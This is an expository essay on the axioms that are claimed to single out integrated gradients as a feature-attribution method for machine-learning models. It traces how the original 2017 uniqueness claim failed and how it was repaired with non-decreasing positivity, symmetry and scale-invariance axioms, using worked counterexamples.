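# Axiom sets that single out integrated gradients

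## Integrated gradients and its first uniqueness claim

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. A user supplies the model, the input to explain and a reference input called the baseline. The method returns one number per feature, and these numbers add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output might be the score for "dog". The numbers can be laid over the picture as a heat map showing which pixels raised or lowered that score.

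In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG and applied it to image classifiers, a network that grades diabetic eye disease, two language models and a chemistry model. They also claimed that, among a broad class of methods, only IG satisfies a short list of axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable method should have. The claim was wrong as stated. Later authors have restored it several times, each time by adding an axiom or narrowing the class of methods, so whether uniqueness is a reason to use IG depends on those changes.

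Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a reliable experiment for evaluating attribution methods. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and checks whether the score drops. But the score may drop only because a photograph with scattered pixels changed looks unlike anything in the training data. When a heat map looks odd, the cause may be the model, the altered picture or the attribution method, and they knew of no test that could distinguish these.

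### From slopes to shares

The model $F$ is a function of $n$ features that outputs one number. The input is $x$ and the baseline is $x'$. An attribution method is a rule $A$ that returns a number $A_i(x,x',F)$ for each feature $i$.

The baseline represents the absence of any input signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision and an all-zero vector for text, and they advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the input gets an attribution of exactly zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that this is a problem when the black pixels belong to the object of interest, such as a blackbird.

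A simple way to attribute a model's output to its features is to use the model's slopes at the input. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed, so multiplying it by $x_i-x'_i$ gives a rough estimate of feature $i$'s contribution. This estimate can be badly wrong, as it is for the one-feature model $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With baseline 0 and input 2, the feature accounts for the whole increase of 1, but its estimated contribution is zero because the slope at 2 is zero.

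The remedy is to collect slopes all the way from baseline to input. Pick a curve $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $x'$ when $t=0$ and reaches $x$ when $t=1$. Over a tiny stretch of the curve, the output changes by the slope in feature 1 times the movement of feature 1, plus the same product for feature 2, and so on. Credit each product to its own feature, do this for every stretch, and add up. As the stretches shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

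$$A^{\gamma}_i(x,x',F)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

Any method of this form is a path method. IG is the path method that uses the straight line $\gamma(t)=x'+t(x-x')$. Write $d=x-x'$ for the displacement from baseline to input. On that line feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $d_i$, which comes out in front:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x',F)=d_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t\,d\big)\,dt .$$

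IG multiplies the average slope in feature $i$ along the line by the distance that feature $i$ travels. In the one-feature example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so IG attributes the full 1 to the feature. On a real network, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough.

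Economists had the formula decades earlier. In cost sharing, $F$ is the cost of a joint project, $x_i$ is the amount that participant $i$ demands from it, and the attributions are what each participant pays. Economists call the straight-line rule the Aumann-Shapley method, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1974. Much of the mathematics used to defend IG comes from that literature, and so does the first mistake in that defense.

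### Four axioms

The uniqueness results draw on a shared set of four axioms. The wording here follows *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025).

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the change in output, $\sum_i A_i(x,x',F)=F(x)-F(x')$. IG meets it because the products it hands out at each point of the line add up to the rate of change of $F$ along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change.
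- Linearity: for any models $F$ and $G$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$, $A(x,x',aF+bG)=a\,A(x,x',F)+b\,A(x,x',G)$. IG meets it because differentiation and integration are both linear.
- Dummy: if $F$ never varies in feature $i$, whatever values the other features take, then $A_i(x,x',F)=0$. IG meets it because the slope in that feature is zero everywhere on the line.
- Implementation invariance: $A$ depends only on which function the model computes, and not on how the model computes it. IG meets it because it uses only the slopes of $F$, and two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes.

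The 2017 proof of completeness assumed only that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. IG can also be undefined on particular lines. The model $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no partial derivatives where $x_1=x_2$, which includes every point on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz models (the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved), provided that $F$ is differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks are Lipschitz, but whether they meet the second condition depends on the path.

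Some methods in real use break implementation invariance. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of Deep SHAP, which assigns credit layer by layer. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature going from 0 to 1, Deep SHAP gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$. If the network first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, the features get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though the function is the same.

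### One model, four answers

A small model shows how much these axioms leave open. Let $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output goes from 0 to 1, so the two features have one unit of credit to divide between them. The slopes are $x_2^2$ in the first feature and $2x_1x_2$ in the second.

On the straight line both features equal $t$, the slopes are $t^2$ and $2t^2$, and IG gives $(1/3,\,2/3)$. A path that moves $x_1$ from 0 to 1 first, then $x_2$, gives $(0,\,1)$. While $x_1$ moves, $x_2$ is still 0, so the output does not change and $x_1$ gets no attribution. The output rises by 1 only when $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets all of it. Moving $x_2$ first reverses the result.

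The Shapley-Shubik method, also from cost sharing, switches the features one at a time from baseline value to input value and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. It then averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

| Method | Route from (0,0) to (1,1) | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_1$ first | via (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
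| $x_2$ first | via (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley-Shubik | average of the two cornered routes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All four methods satisfy all four axioms. The reasons given above for IG also apply to the two cornered paths, since none of them requires a straight path. Shapley-Shubik satisfies the axioms because averaging preserves each one, as long as the weights do not depend on the model. Other weighted averages of the cornered paths satisfy them for the same reason. If the path that moves $x_2$ first has weight $p$ and the path that moves $x_1$ first has weight $1-p$, the method assigns $(p,\,1-p)$. For this model, the four axioms therefore fix only the total credit and permit every split of it, from all to $x_1$ to all to $x_2$.

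IG and Shapley-Shubik are more closely related than the table suggests. They differ in whether each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value all at once or gradually. Sundararajan and Najmi picture the possible inputs as a cube with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. Shapley-Shubik uses paths along the edges, and IG uses the diagonal. Splitting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and applying the Shapley average to the steps instead of the whole features gives $x_1$ a credit of $(2m+1)/(6m)$ for $x_1x_2^2$. The credit is 1/2 for one step, which is the Shapley-Shubik value, 5/12 for two steps and 0.35 for ten. It tends to 1/3, the IG value, as the steps get finer.

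### What a uniqueness theorem contains

A theorem that singles out one method from many is called a characterization. The term is common in the study of voting, where Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, use it for a result showing that a given rule, or family of rules, is the only one to satisfy some combination of axioms. They suggest treating an axiom as the set of all rules that satisfy it. Combining axioms then means intersecting their sets, and characterizing a single rule means proving that the intersection contains only that rule.

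Besides its axioms, a uniqueness theorem has to specify which methods it considers and which functions they are applied to. Some theorems about IG consider every rule that assigns numbers to features, while others consider only path methods with monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. *Uniqueness* can also mean something narrower. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) has a theorem that takes the path as an input, so the axioms determine only how to divide the credit along it. The class of functions also limits where a theorem applies. A proof for smooth models does not automatically cover networks with kinks, and a proof for functions that never decrease may be no use for a classifier.

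To find out what an axiom contributes, drop it and look for the method that gets in. (The logical independence of axioms has a place of its own in the user's guide that opens Thomson's *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications* (2001).) The shared axioms pass this test easily:

- Without completeness, slope at the input times distance gets in. On $x_1x_2^2$ it assigns $(1,2)$, three units of credit for a rise of one.
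- Without dummy, a method can split the change equally among all features. Add a third feature that the model ignores, and it collects a third of the credit.
- Without linearity, a method can split the change equally among the features that the model actually uses. With the same baseline and input, it gives $(1,0)$ for the model $x_1$ and $(0,2)$ for the model $2x_2$, but $(1.5,\,1.5)$ for their sum.

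Lundstrom and colleagues define a method as a rule that takes the function itself as its argument. Implementation invariance then needs no separate axiom, because the rule's output cannot depend on how the function is implemented.

Sundararajan and Najmi used this test to find a published error. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the popular SHAP method, had claimed that symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features get equal credit, was redundant in one axiomatization of the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi dropped symmetry and found another method that satisfies all the remaining axioms. It switches the features from their baseline values to their input values in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in output. For $x_1x_2x_3$, with all features at 1 in the input, this method gives all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives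 each a third.

Passing the test shows that an axiom has some effect, but not that anyone should want it. Endriss and Schmidtlein remark that an axiom in this field is proposed as a desirable property, whereas a logician's axiom is proposed as true. They add that the case for an axiom in this field has to come from outside the mathematics.

### The argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. For the proof, they cited a 2004 theorem on cost sharing by the economist Eric Friedman. They then argued that IG is the only symmetry-preserving path method. A method is symmetry-preserving if it gives two features equal attributions whenever swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal input values and equal baseline values.

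Symmetry does not directly constrain attributions for $x_1x_2^2$, because swapping the features changes the output. But it can exclude a method because of its attributions for another model. The features of $x_1x_2$ are interchangeable, yet with the same baseline and input, the path that moves $x_1$ first gives $(0,1)$ and the path that moves $x_2$ first gives $(1,0)$. Symmetry therefore excludes both methods for every model. IG and Shapley-Shubik each give $(1/2,\,1/2)$ and remain candidates.

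The 2017 paper concedes in a remark that Shapley-Shubik satisfies every axiom IG does if averages over several paths are allowed. Its example is $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, which determines the minimum, while Shapley-Shubik gives half to each feature, and the paper calls a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". It gives decent reasons to prefer IG, but they are practical rather than axiomatic. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to evaluate them all, and even one sampled order takes 10,000 calls to the network. Shapley-Shubik also evaluates the model on mixtures of input and baseline features that may resemble nothing in its training data.

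Lundstrom and colleagues refuted the first step of the argument, from the axioms to path methods, after the second step had already been refuted. They found that Friedman's theorem covers only smooth cost functions that never decrease, with the baseline at zero, and only methods that never assign anyone a negative share of the cost. This last restriction was part of the definition of a method, but it acted as an extra axiom. The conditions are sensible for costs, but a deep network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Once they are, a method whose path doubles back on itself satisfies all four axioms but lies outside the class that Friedman's theorem describes.

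They also pointed out that "path methods" in the 2017 claim has to include averages of path methods, since averages satisfy the axioms too. This leaves a gap between the two steps even if each were sound. The axioms allow averages of path methods, but the symmetry argument applies only to single paths, so it doesn't rule out Shapley-Shubik, which is an average.

Lerma and Lucas had already refuted the symmetry step in 2021. The axiom constrains a path only when two features share both their baseline value and their input value; otherwise the path need not be straight. They did not count this against IG, because a straight line was still the simplest path that preserves symmetry and they saw no reason to replace it without a justification.

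## Non-negative attributions for non-decreasing models

The theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed in 2017 is about dividing bills. Eric Friedman stated it in a 1997 working paper, *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, and gave a direct proof in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). In the form that Lundstrom and colleagues use, a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods:

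$$A_i(x,F)=\int A_i^{\gamma}(x,F)\,d\mu^{x}(\gamma).$$

Here $\mu^x$ is a probability distribution over the monotone paths from $0$ to $x$. It may depend on the demands $x$ but not on the cost function $F$.

The term "cost-sharing method" implicitly includes the conditions listed earlier: a zero baseline, smooth costs that never fall as demand rises, and no negative shares. Meeting no demand must also cost nothing. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) includes the same sign restrictions in its definitions for whole-unit demands.

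Whole units also make it easy to see what the ban on negative shares does. Suppose two participants demand one unit each. The amount that serving a participant adds to the cost depends on whether that participant comes first or second. Linearity and dummy make each share a weighted sum of that participant's two amounts, and completeness means a single number $p$ determines all the weights. Participant 1 pays $p$ times the amount for coming second plus $1-p$ times the amount for coming first, and the weights are swapped for participant 2.

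So far $p$ can be any number. If the project costs 1 when both take part and 0 otherwise, the shares are $p$ and $1-p$. With $p=2$, participant 1 pays 2 and participant 2 receives 1. Banning negative shares restricts $p$ to between 0 and 1, so $p$ is a probability and the method is an average over the two orders of service.

Shifting the features easily moves a neural network's non-zero baseline to zero. Requiring non-negative attributions is a harder problem, because a network's output, unlike a cost, can fall as a feature rises.

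Sun and Sundararajan had already noticed this difference in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011). They wrote that attribution allows decreasing functions and negative shares, and they only suspected that a version of Friedman's result would still hold. They also included a condition on signs as a separate axiom and used it to prove a representation theorem for multilinear functions, which are sums of products in which no variable is raised to a power above one. The 2017 IG paper, which shares an author with theirs, had no such axiom.

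### Paths that double back

The first counterexample of Lundstrom and colleagues uses the model $F=x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The output is 0 at both points. The path between them goes through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. On the first leg, $x_1$ is 0, so the output stays at 0. On the second, $x_1$ rises while $x_2$ is 1, so $x_1$ receives an attribution of 1. On the third, $x_2$ falls back to 0 and receives $-1$, which makes the attributions for the whole path $(1,-1)$.

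This path method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, for the same reasons as any other path method. But no average of monotone path methods can produce it. The partial derivatives of $x_1x_2$ are never negative on the unit square, and a monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ never decreases a feature, so the attributions along such a path are never negative. The 2017 claim is therefore false when read as Friedman's theorem for networks.

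The detour gives an even worse result on the model $x_1-x_1x_2$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between baseline and input, and $x_1$ is the only feature that differs between them. The detour attributes the whole increase to $x_2$, because the output changes only on the last leg, where $x_2$ moves. The 2017 paper had an axiom against this, called sensitivity(a), which requires that if only one feature changes and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The paper dropped the axiom from the uniqueness argument on the ground that completeness implies it. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is true of monotone path methods but not of path methods in general.

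Restoring sensitivity(a) would remove this detour but not every path that doubles back. The second counterexample comes from a claim in Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020). *Attribution in Scale and Space* proposed Blur IG, which follows a path from a completely blurred image to the sharp one. To justify path methods in general, the paper claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance (ASI), under which changing a feature's unit or zero point doesn't change the attributions. It cited Friedman for the proof.

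Lundstrom and colleagues answered with a path that goes once around the unit square and then takes the diagonal. For any other baseline and input, they stretch the same path to fit, which is what makes the method satisfy ASI. A feature with equal baseline and input values never moves on the stretched path, so sensitivity(a) holds as well. On the running example $x_1x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the credit builds up like this:

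| Leg | What happens | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | output stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | $x_2$ raises the output to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | $x_1$ lowers it to 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | output stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,1) | the IG diagonal | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | | −2/3 | 5/3 |

Each extra lap in this direction moves another unit of credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and a lap in the other direction moves one back. Averaging such methods gives the values in between. So even with ASI, the axioms allow $x_1$ to get any amount of credit, positive or negative, as long as $x_2$ gets the rest.

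### The missing axiom

Lundstrom and colleagues restore the condition on signs as an explicit axiom, non-decreasing positivity (NDP). Call $F$ non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$ if its output never falls along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$. Then NDP requires

$$A_i(x,x',F)\ge 0\ \text{ for every feature } i,\ \text{ whenever } F \text{ is non-decreasing from } x' \text{ to } x.$$

The definition requires that the output of $F$ never decrease as a feature moves from its baseline value to its input value. If the input value is below the baseline value, this means that lowering the feature must never lower the output.

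Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reason that if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, then no feature has contributed to a decrease, so none should get a negative attribution. The looping path fails this requirement because $x_1x_2^2$ is non-decreasing from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, yet $x_1$ gets $-2/3$.

NDP applies only when the model is non-decreasing in every feature at once, so it looks weaker than what a lender would probably want. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on attribution for financial models, states the requirement for one feature at a time. In its credit-scoring example, the probability of default rises with the number of past-due payments, so that feature should get a positive attribution, whatever the rest of the model does.

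Together with linearity and dummy, however, NDP implies the one-feature version. Suppose each feature's input value is above its baseline value, and the model never falls as past-due payments rise but may fall as income rises. Adding a large enough multiple of income, and of any other feature that needs it, makes the sum non-decreasing in every feature. NDP then gives past-due payments a non-negative share of the sum. The added terms do not depend on past-due payments, so by dummy they contribute nothing to that share, and by linearity the share in the original model is also non-negative. Lundstrom and colleagues prove this for all Lipschitz models.

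### The theorem and its proof

With NDP added, Friedman's result carries over. For models with continuous slopes, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. (A further theorem extends this to ReLU networks under conditions on the paths.)

One direction has a short proof. If the model is non-decreasing from baseline to input, then at every point on a monotone path, the slope in each feature times the change in that feature is at least zero. A feature's attribution is the sum of these products along the path, so it cannot be negative, and neither can an average of such attributions over several monotone paths.

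For the other direction, take any method $A$ that satisfies the four axioms. The idea is to turn an arbitrary model into a legitimate cost function, apply Friedman's theorem, and then undo the change.

We can measure each feature by its distance from the baseline, in the direction of the input. The baseline then becomes zero and the input becomes a list of non-negative numbers, as in cost sharing. Subtracting the constant $F(x')$ makes the output at the baseline zero without changing any attribution.

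Cost sharing also involves only demands between $0$ and $x$, while a network has outputs everywhere, so the next step is to show that $A$ depends only on the function's values inside the box of points whose features all lie between their baseline and input values. Suppose $G$ and $H$ agree inside the box. Their difference is zero there, so both $G-H$ and $H-G$ count as non-decreasing from baseline to input. By NDP, both get non-negative attributions. By linearity, the attributions of $H-G$ are the negatives of those of $G-H$, so all of them are zero, and $G$ and $H$ get the same attributions.

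The box is closed and bounded and the slopes are continuous, so no slope falls below some finite limit. Choose constants $c_i$ large enough that $F(y)+\sum_i c_iy_i$ is non-decreasing in every feature. On functions like this, NDP guarantees that $A$ never gives a negative share, which is exactly what Friedman's theorem needs. In the shifted coordinates, where the baseline is zero, the theorem gives

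$$A_i\Big(F+\sum_j c_jy_j\Big)=\int A_i^{\gamma}(F)\,d\mu(\gamma)+c_ix_i .$$

The last term appears because every path method attributes exactly $c_ix_i$ to feature $i$ for the linear part. So does $A$, by linearity, dummy and completeness. Subtracting $c_ix_i$ from both sides leaves $A_i(F)$ as an average over monotone paths. The distribution $\mu$ is the same for every cost function, so the size of the constants does not matter.

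For example, the model $x_1-2x_1x_2$ goes from 0 to $-1$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and its slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ go as low as $-1$ and $-2$. Adding $x_1+2x_2$ gives $2x_1+2x_2-2x_1x_2$, which is non-decreasing on the unit square. IG splits this function's rise of 2 into $(1,1)$. Subtracting the linear part's attributions, $(1,2)$, leaves $(0,-1)$, which IG also gives directly for the original model.

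*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, objects that every characterization of IG fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The NDP theorem does not fix the class in advance. It starts from all rules that assign numbers to features and derives path methods from them. But it does not pick a path, so it does not characterize IG by itself.

### Is a ban on looping paths justified?

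NDP excludes some paths that people use, because those paths reverse direction. It also excludes a path that goes around the square before setting off, but such a path seems contrived, and it's hard to imagine anyone wanting one.

Lundstrom and colleagues mention one themselves. Conductance is a method, introduced by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan in 2018, for attributing an output to neurons inside a network instead of to input features. Split the network into a first part $H$, which turns the input into neuron values, and a second part $G$, which turns those values into the output. As the input moves along the straight line $\gamma$, the neuron values trace a curve $H(\gamma(t))$. The conductance of neuron $j$ is

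$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial H_j}\big(H(\gamma(t))\big)\,\frac{d\,H_j(\gamma(t))}{dt}\,dt ,$$

which is a path method applied to $G$ along that curve. A neuron can switch on and off again on the way, so the curve need not be monotone.

Suppose an input $t$ rises from 0 to 1, one neuron has the value $t$, another has the value $4t(1-t)$, and $G$ multiplies the two neurons' values. These values start at $(0,0)$ and end at $(1,0)$, as in the first counterexample, and the conductances are $(2/3,-2/3)$. The negative conductance makes sense here because the second neuron rises while the first is small and falls while the first is large, so its changes lower the output overall.

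Some evidence suggests that conductance is useful. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the neurons in a convolutional layer of ResNet-152, an image classifier, by average conductance and set them to zero in order. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the highest-ranked neurons first, and stayed higher than under random removal when they removed the lowest-ranked first. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. They did not compare conductance with a straight path between the same neuron values, so the experiment does not show that the reversals help.

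I don't think conductance counts against NDP for input features.

 

The first part of the network determines the curve, which traces how the neurons respond as the input changes, whereas a detour among input features is only a choice by the method's designer. Conductance also uses $H$, but the theorem is about rules that use only a function and two endpoints.

Blur IG is a harder case because it attributes to pixels. If an image has a single bright pixel on an unbounded black background, the completely blurred image is black too. As the blur decreases, light concentrates toward the bright pixel, and the black pixel next to it brightens and then darkens again, so its path reverses. For a model that multiplies the two pixels' values, Blur IG breaks NDP by giving the black pixel a negative attribution, because that pixel brightens while its neighbour is faint and darkens while its neighbour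 is bright. Friedman's theorem yields only monotone paths, so it could not have justified Blur IG even if it had applied to networks.

Xu and colleagues chose their path for a reason that NDP does not account for. Blurring removes detail without creating new edges or spots, so a change in the score should not come from an accidental new object in the picture. They also wanted to avoid the way a black baseline suppresses dark but important features. NDP makes that problem unavoidable, because a feature with equal baseline and input values stays constant on a monotone path, so every method that satisfies the four axioms of the theorem gives a black pixel zero against a black baseline. This is reasonable for a credit score, where a feature at its reference value has arguably contributed nothing, but it is a drawback for a photograph of a blackbird. The plain rationale for NDP leaves out this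 drawback.

### What the axioms leave without NDP

Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that the methods satisfying the original axioms without NDP are exactly the averages of path methods, including those whose paths loop. They add that the paths for each input must not exceed some maximum length. Without this limit, the average may not exist. For $x_1x_2$, a path that makes $n$ clockwise laps before taking the diagonal gives $(1/2+n,\,1/2-n)$. If paths with $2, 4, 8, \dots$ laps have probabilities $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$, each path adds more than 1 to the average credit of $x_1$, so that average is infinite.

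They left the conjecture open, and no published proof or refutation seems to have followed. But a small change to IG shows that it needs at least one more condition. For models with continuous second derivatives, let

$$M=\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}(x),$$

and add $M$ to the IG attribution of feature 1 and subtract it from that of feature 2. The total is unchanged, $M$ is linear in $F$, and $M$ is zero if the model ignores either feature. All the axioms in the conjecture hold.

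The modified method is not an average over paths of limited length, because such an average can never give a feature more than the maximum length times the steepest slope in that feature. At input $(1,1)$, the model $\sin(N(x_1-1))\sin(N(x_2-1))/N$ has $M$ equal to $N$, but its slopes are no steeper than 1 for every $N$. Requiring that models with nearly equal slopes get nearly equal attributions would exclude the modified method, and the question appears to be open under that added requirement. The example also does not apply to networks built only from linear layers and ReLUs, because their $M$ is zero wherever it exists.

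NDP excludes the modified method without any extra condition. On $x_1x_2^2$ it gives $(7/3,\,-4/3)$, a negative number for a non-decreasing model.

### What survives

All four methods first distinguished in the running example satisfy NDP. The two cornered paths and the straight line are monotone, and Shapley-Shubik is an average of the cornered ones. Every other monotone path, however lopsided, also satisfies NDP, as does every average of monotone paths.

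Under the theorem, the distribution over paths can also change with the baseline and the input. A method could move $x_1$ first for one photograph and $x_2$ first for a nearly identical one, and still satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP. For $x_1x_2^2$, NDP narrows the possible credit for $x_1$ from any number to the range from 0 to 1, but the four axioms do not single out IG's value of 1/3.

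## Symmetry and invariance to units

The symmetry-preserving axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues used to select the straight line, requires for interchangeable features $i$ and $j$ that

$$A_i(x,x',F)=A_j(x,x',F)\quad\text{whenever } x_i=x_j \text{ and } x'_i=x'_j .$$

The symmetry axiom is hard to object to. If the model treats two features alike and both go from the same baseline value to the same input value, there is no reason to give them unequal credit.

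For $x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP allow the credit for $x_1$ to be anything from 0 to 1. Adding symmetry narrows the range to between 1/3, the IG value, and 1/2, the Shapley-Shubik value. The other axioms leave only methods that average path attributions over a random monotone path. For a point below the diagonal, let $p$ be the probability that the random path passes above it. By symmetry, the path passes above the point's mirror image with probability $1-p$. A monotone path that passes above the mirror image also passes above the point itself, so $p$ is at least 1/2. The credit for $x_1$ falls as $p$ rises, and $p$ is 1/2 for Shapley-Shubik and 1 for IG.

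### Features with different values

The symmetry axiom constrains only features that have the same input value and the same baseline value, so a path method can satisfy it by following the straight line when features match in both values and another path when they don't.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example. With $d_i=x_i-x'_i$ as before, their path is

$$\gamma_i(t)=x'_i+d_i\,t^{\,d_i^2}.$$

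Tied features have the same exponent and stay level all the way, so this method is symmetry-preserving. Features with different changes move out of step. For $F=x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1/2)$, the path is $\gamma_1=t$ and $\gamma_2=\tfrac12t^{1/4}$. The second feature has covered half its distance when the first has covered a sixteenth. The attributions are

$$A_1=\int_0^1\tfrac12t^{1/4}\,dt=0.4,\qquad A_2=\int_0^1 t\cdot\tfrac18t^{-3/4}\,dt=0.1,$$

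while IG gives 0.25 to each. On the running example $x_1x_2^2$, with the same baseline and input, IG gives $(1/12,\,1/6)$ and the power path gives exactly the reverse, so the two methods disagree about which feature matters more.

Lerma and Lucas had used a different path. They add a bend of size $t(t-1)K$ to the straight line, where $K=(x_1-x_2)^2+(x'_1-x'_2)^2$ is zero when the two features are equal in both the input and the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ and the input $(1,1/2)$, the attributions are roughly $(0.23,\,0.27)$. They choose the bend's sign to keep the path monotone, but this works only if $K$ is no larger than the change in either feature. On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\,0.1)$, for example, the second feature drops below zero before rising to $0.1$. The power path is a cleaner counterexample because it is monotone for every input.

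Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom that covers unequal values. Let $x^*$ and $x'^*$ be the input and baseline with the values of features $i$ and $j$ exchanged. Strong symmetry requires, for any model that is symmetric in $i$ and $j$,

$$A_i(x,x',F)=A_j(x^*,x'^*,F).$$

Strong symmetry relates the attributions for each problem to those for its mirror image, but does not determine either one. Their counterexample follows the straight line except in one pair of mirror-image problems. It goes from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ via $(2,0)$, and from $(0,1)$ to $(1,2)$ via $(0,2)$. For $x_1x_2$, the first route gives $(0,2)$ and the second gives $(2,0)$, as strong symmetry requires, whereas IG gives $(1/2,\,3/2)$ and $(3/2,\,1/2)$.

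The power path also passes this test, because each feature's exponent depends only on that feature's change. It also satisfies anonymity, an axiom used by Sun and Sundararajan. Anonymity requires that renaming the features of any model, symmetric or not, only rename the attributions. A method can therefore treat features alike and still let the size of a feature's change affect when that feature moves.

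Economists have seriously proposed a path with the same property as the power path. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, describes a serial method due to Friedman and Moulin in which all demands rise from zero at the same speed and each stops when it is met. The path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1/2)$ runs along the diagonal to $(1/2,1/2)$ and then straight to the input. For $x_1x_2$ it gives shares of $(3/8,\,1/8)$. The second share stays at 1/8 however large the first demand becomes. Koster considers this kind of protection for small demanders essential to serial cost sharing.

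Friedman and Moulin prove in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* that this path gives the only method that is additive in the cost function, satisfies dummy, and meets two further axioms. The first is that a participant's share never falls as that participant's demand grows, and the second is that shares stay under a cap when the goods are of the same kind.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

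Both the power path and the serial path compare the size of one feature's change with another's. If one feature is a temperature and the other an income, that comparison depends on the units. Affine scale invariance (ASI) rules out this dependence. Let $T$ replace one feature's value $x_i$ by $cx_i+d$, for some constants $c\neq0$ and $d$, and leave the other features alone. ASI requires

$$A(x,x',F)=A\big(T(x),\,T(x'),\,F\circ T^{-1}\big).$$

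The model $F\circ T^{-1}$ first undoes the change of units and then applies $F$. If $F$ takes Fahrenheit and $T$ converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, the new model takes a Celsius reading, converts it to Fahrenheit and computes the same output. Suppose the baseline is 68°F and the input is 86°F, or 20°C and 30°C. The difference between input and baseline shrinks from 18 degrees to 10, but the slope per degree grows by a factor of 1.8. IG multiplies the two, so its attribution stays the same.

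Xu and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, wrote the axiom incorrectly, with formulas that amount to using $F\circ T$ on the right-hand side. A reading of 86°F then becomes 30, and the new model converts the 30 as if it were Fahrenheit and passes about $-1.1$ to $F$. For the model that outputs the temperature, the change in output is 18 on one side of the formula and about 5.6 on the other, so no method that satisfies completeness can satisfy the printed formula. Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the error in a footnote, but the footnote names the 2017 IG paper, which doesn't mention ASI, instead of Sundararajan and Najmi. The intended meaning was clear, because Sundararajan and Najmi explain the axiom with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Sun and Sundararajan had already written the formula correctly in 2011.

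To see the power path break ASI, measure $x_2$ in a unit half as large. Its input value doubles from 1/2 to 1, and the model becomes $x_1x_2/2$, which has the same output as before. Both features now change by 1, so the power path is straight and gives $(0.25,\,0.25)$ instead of $(0.4,\,0.1)$. Each row below describes the same situation in a different unit for $x_2$:

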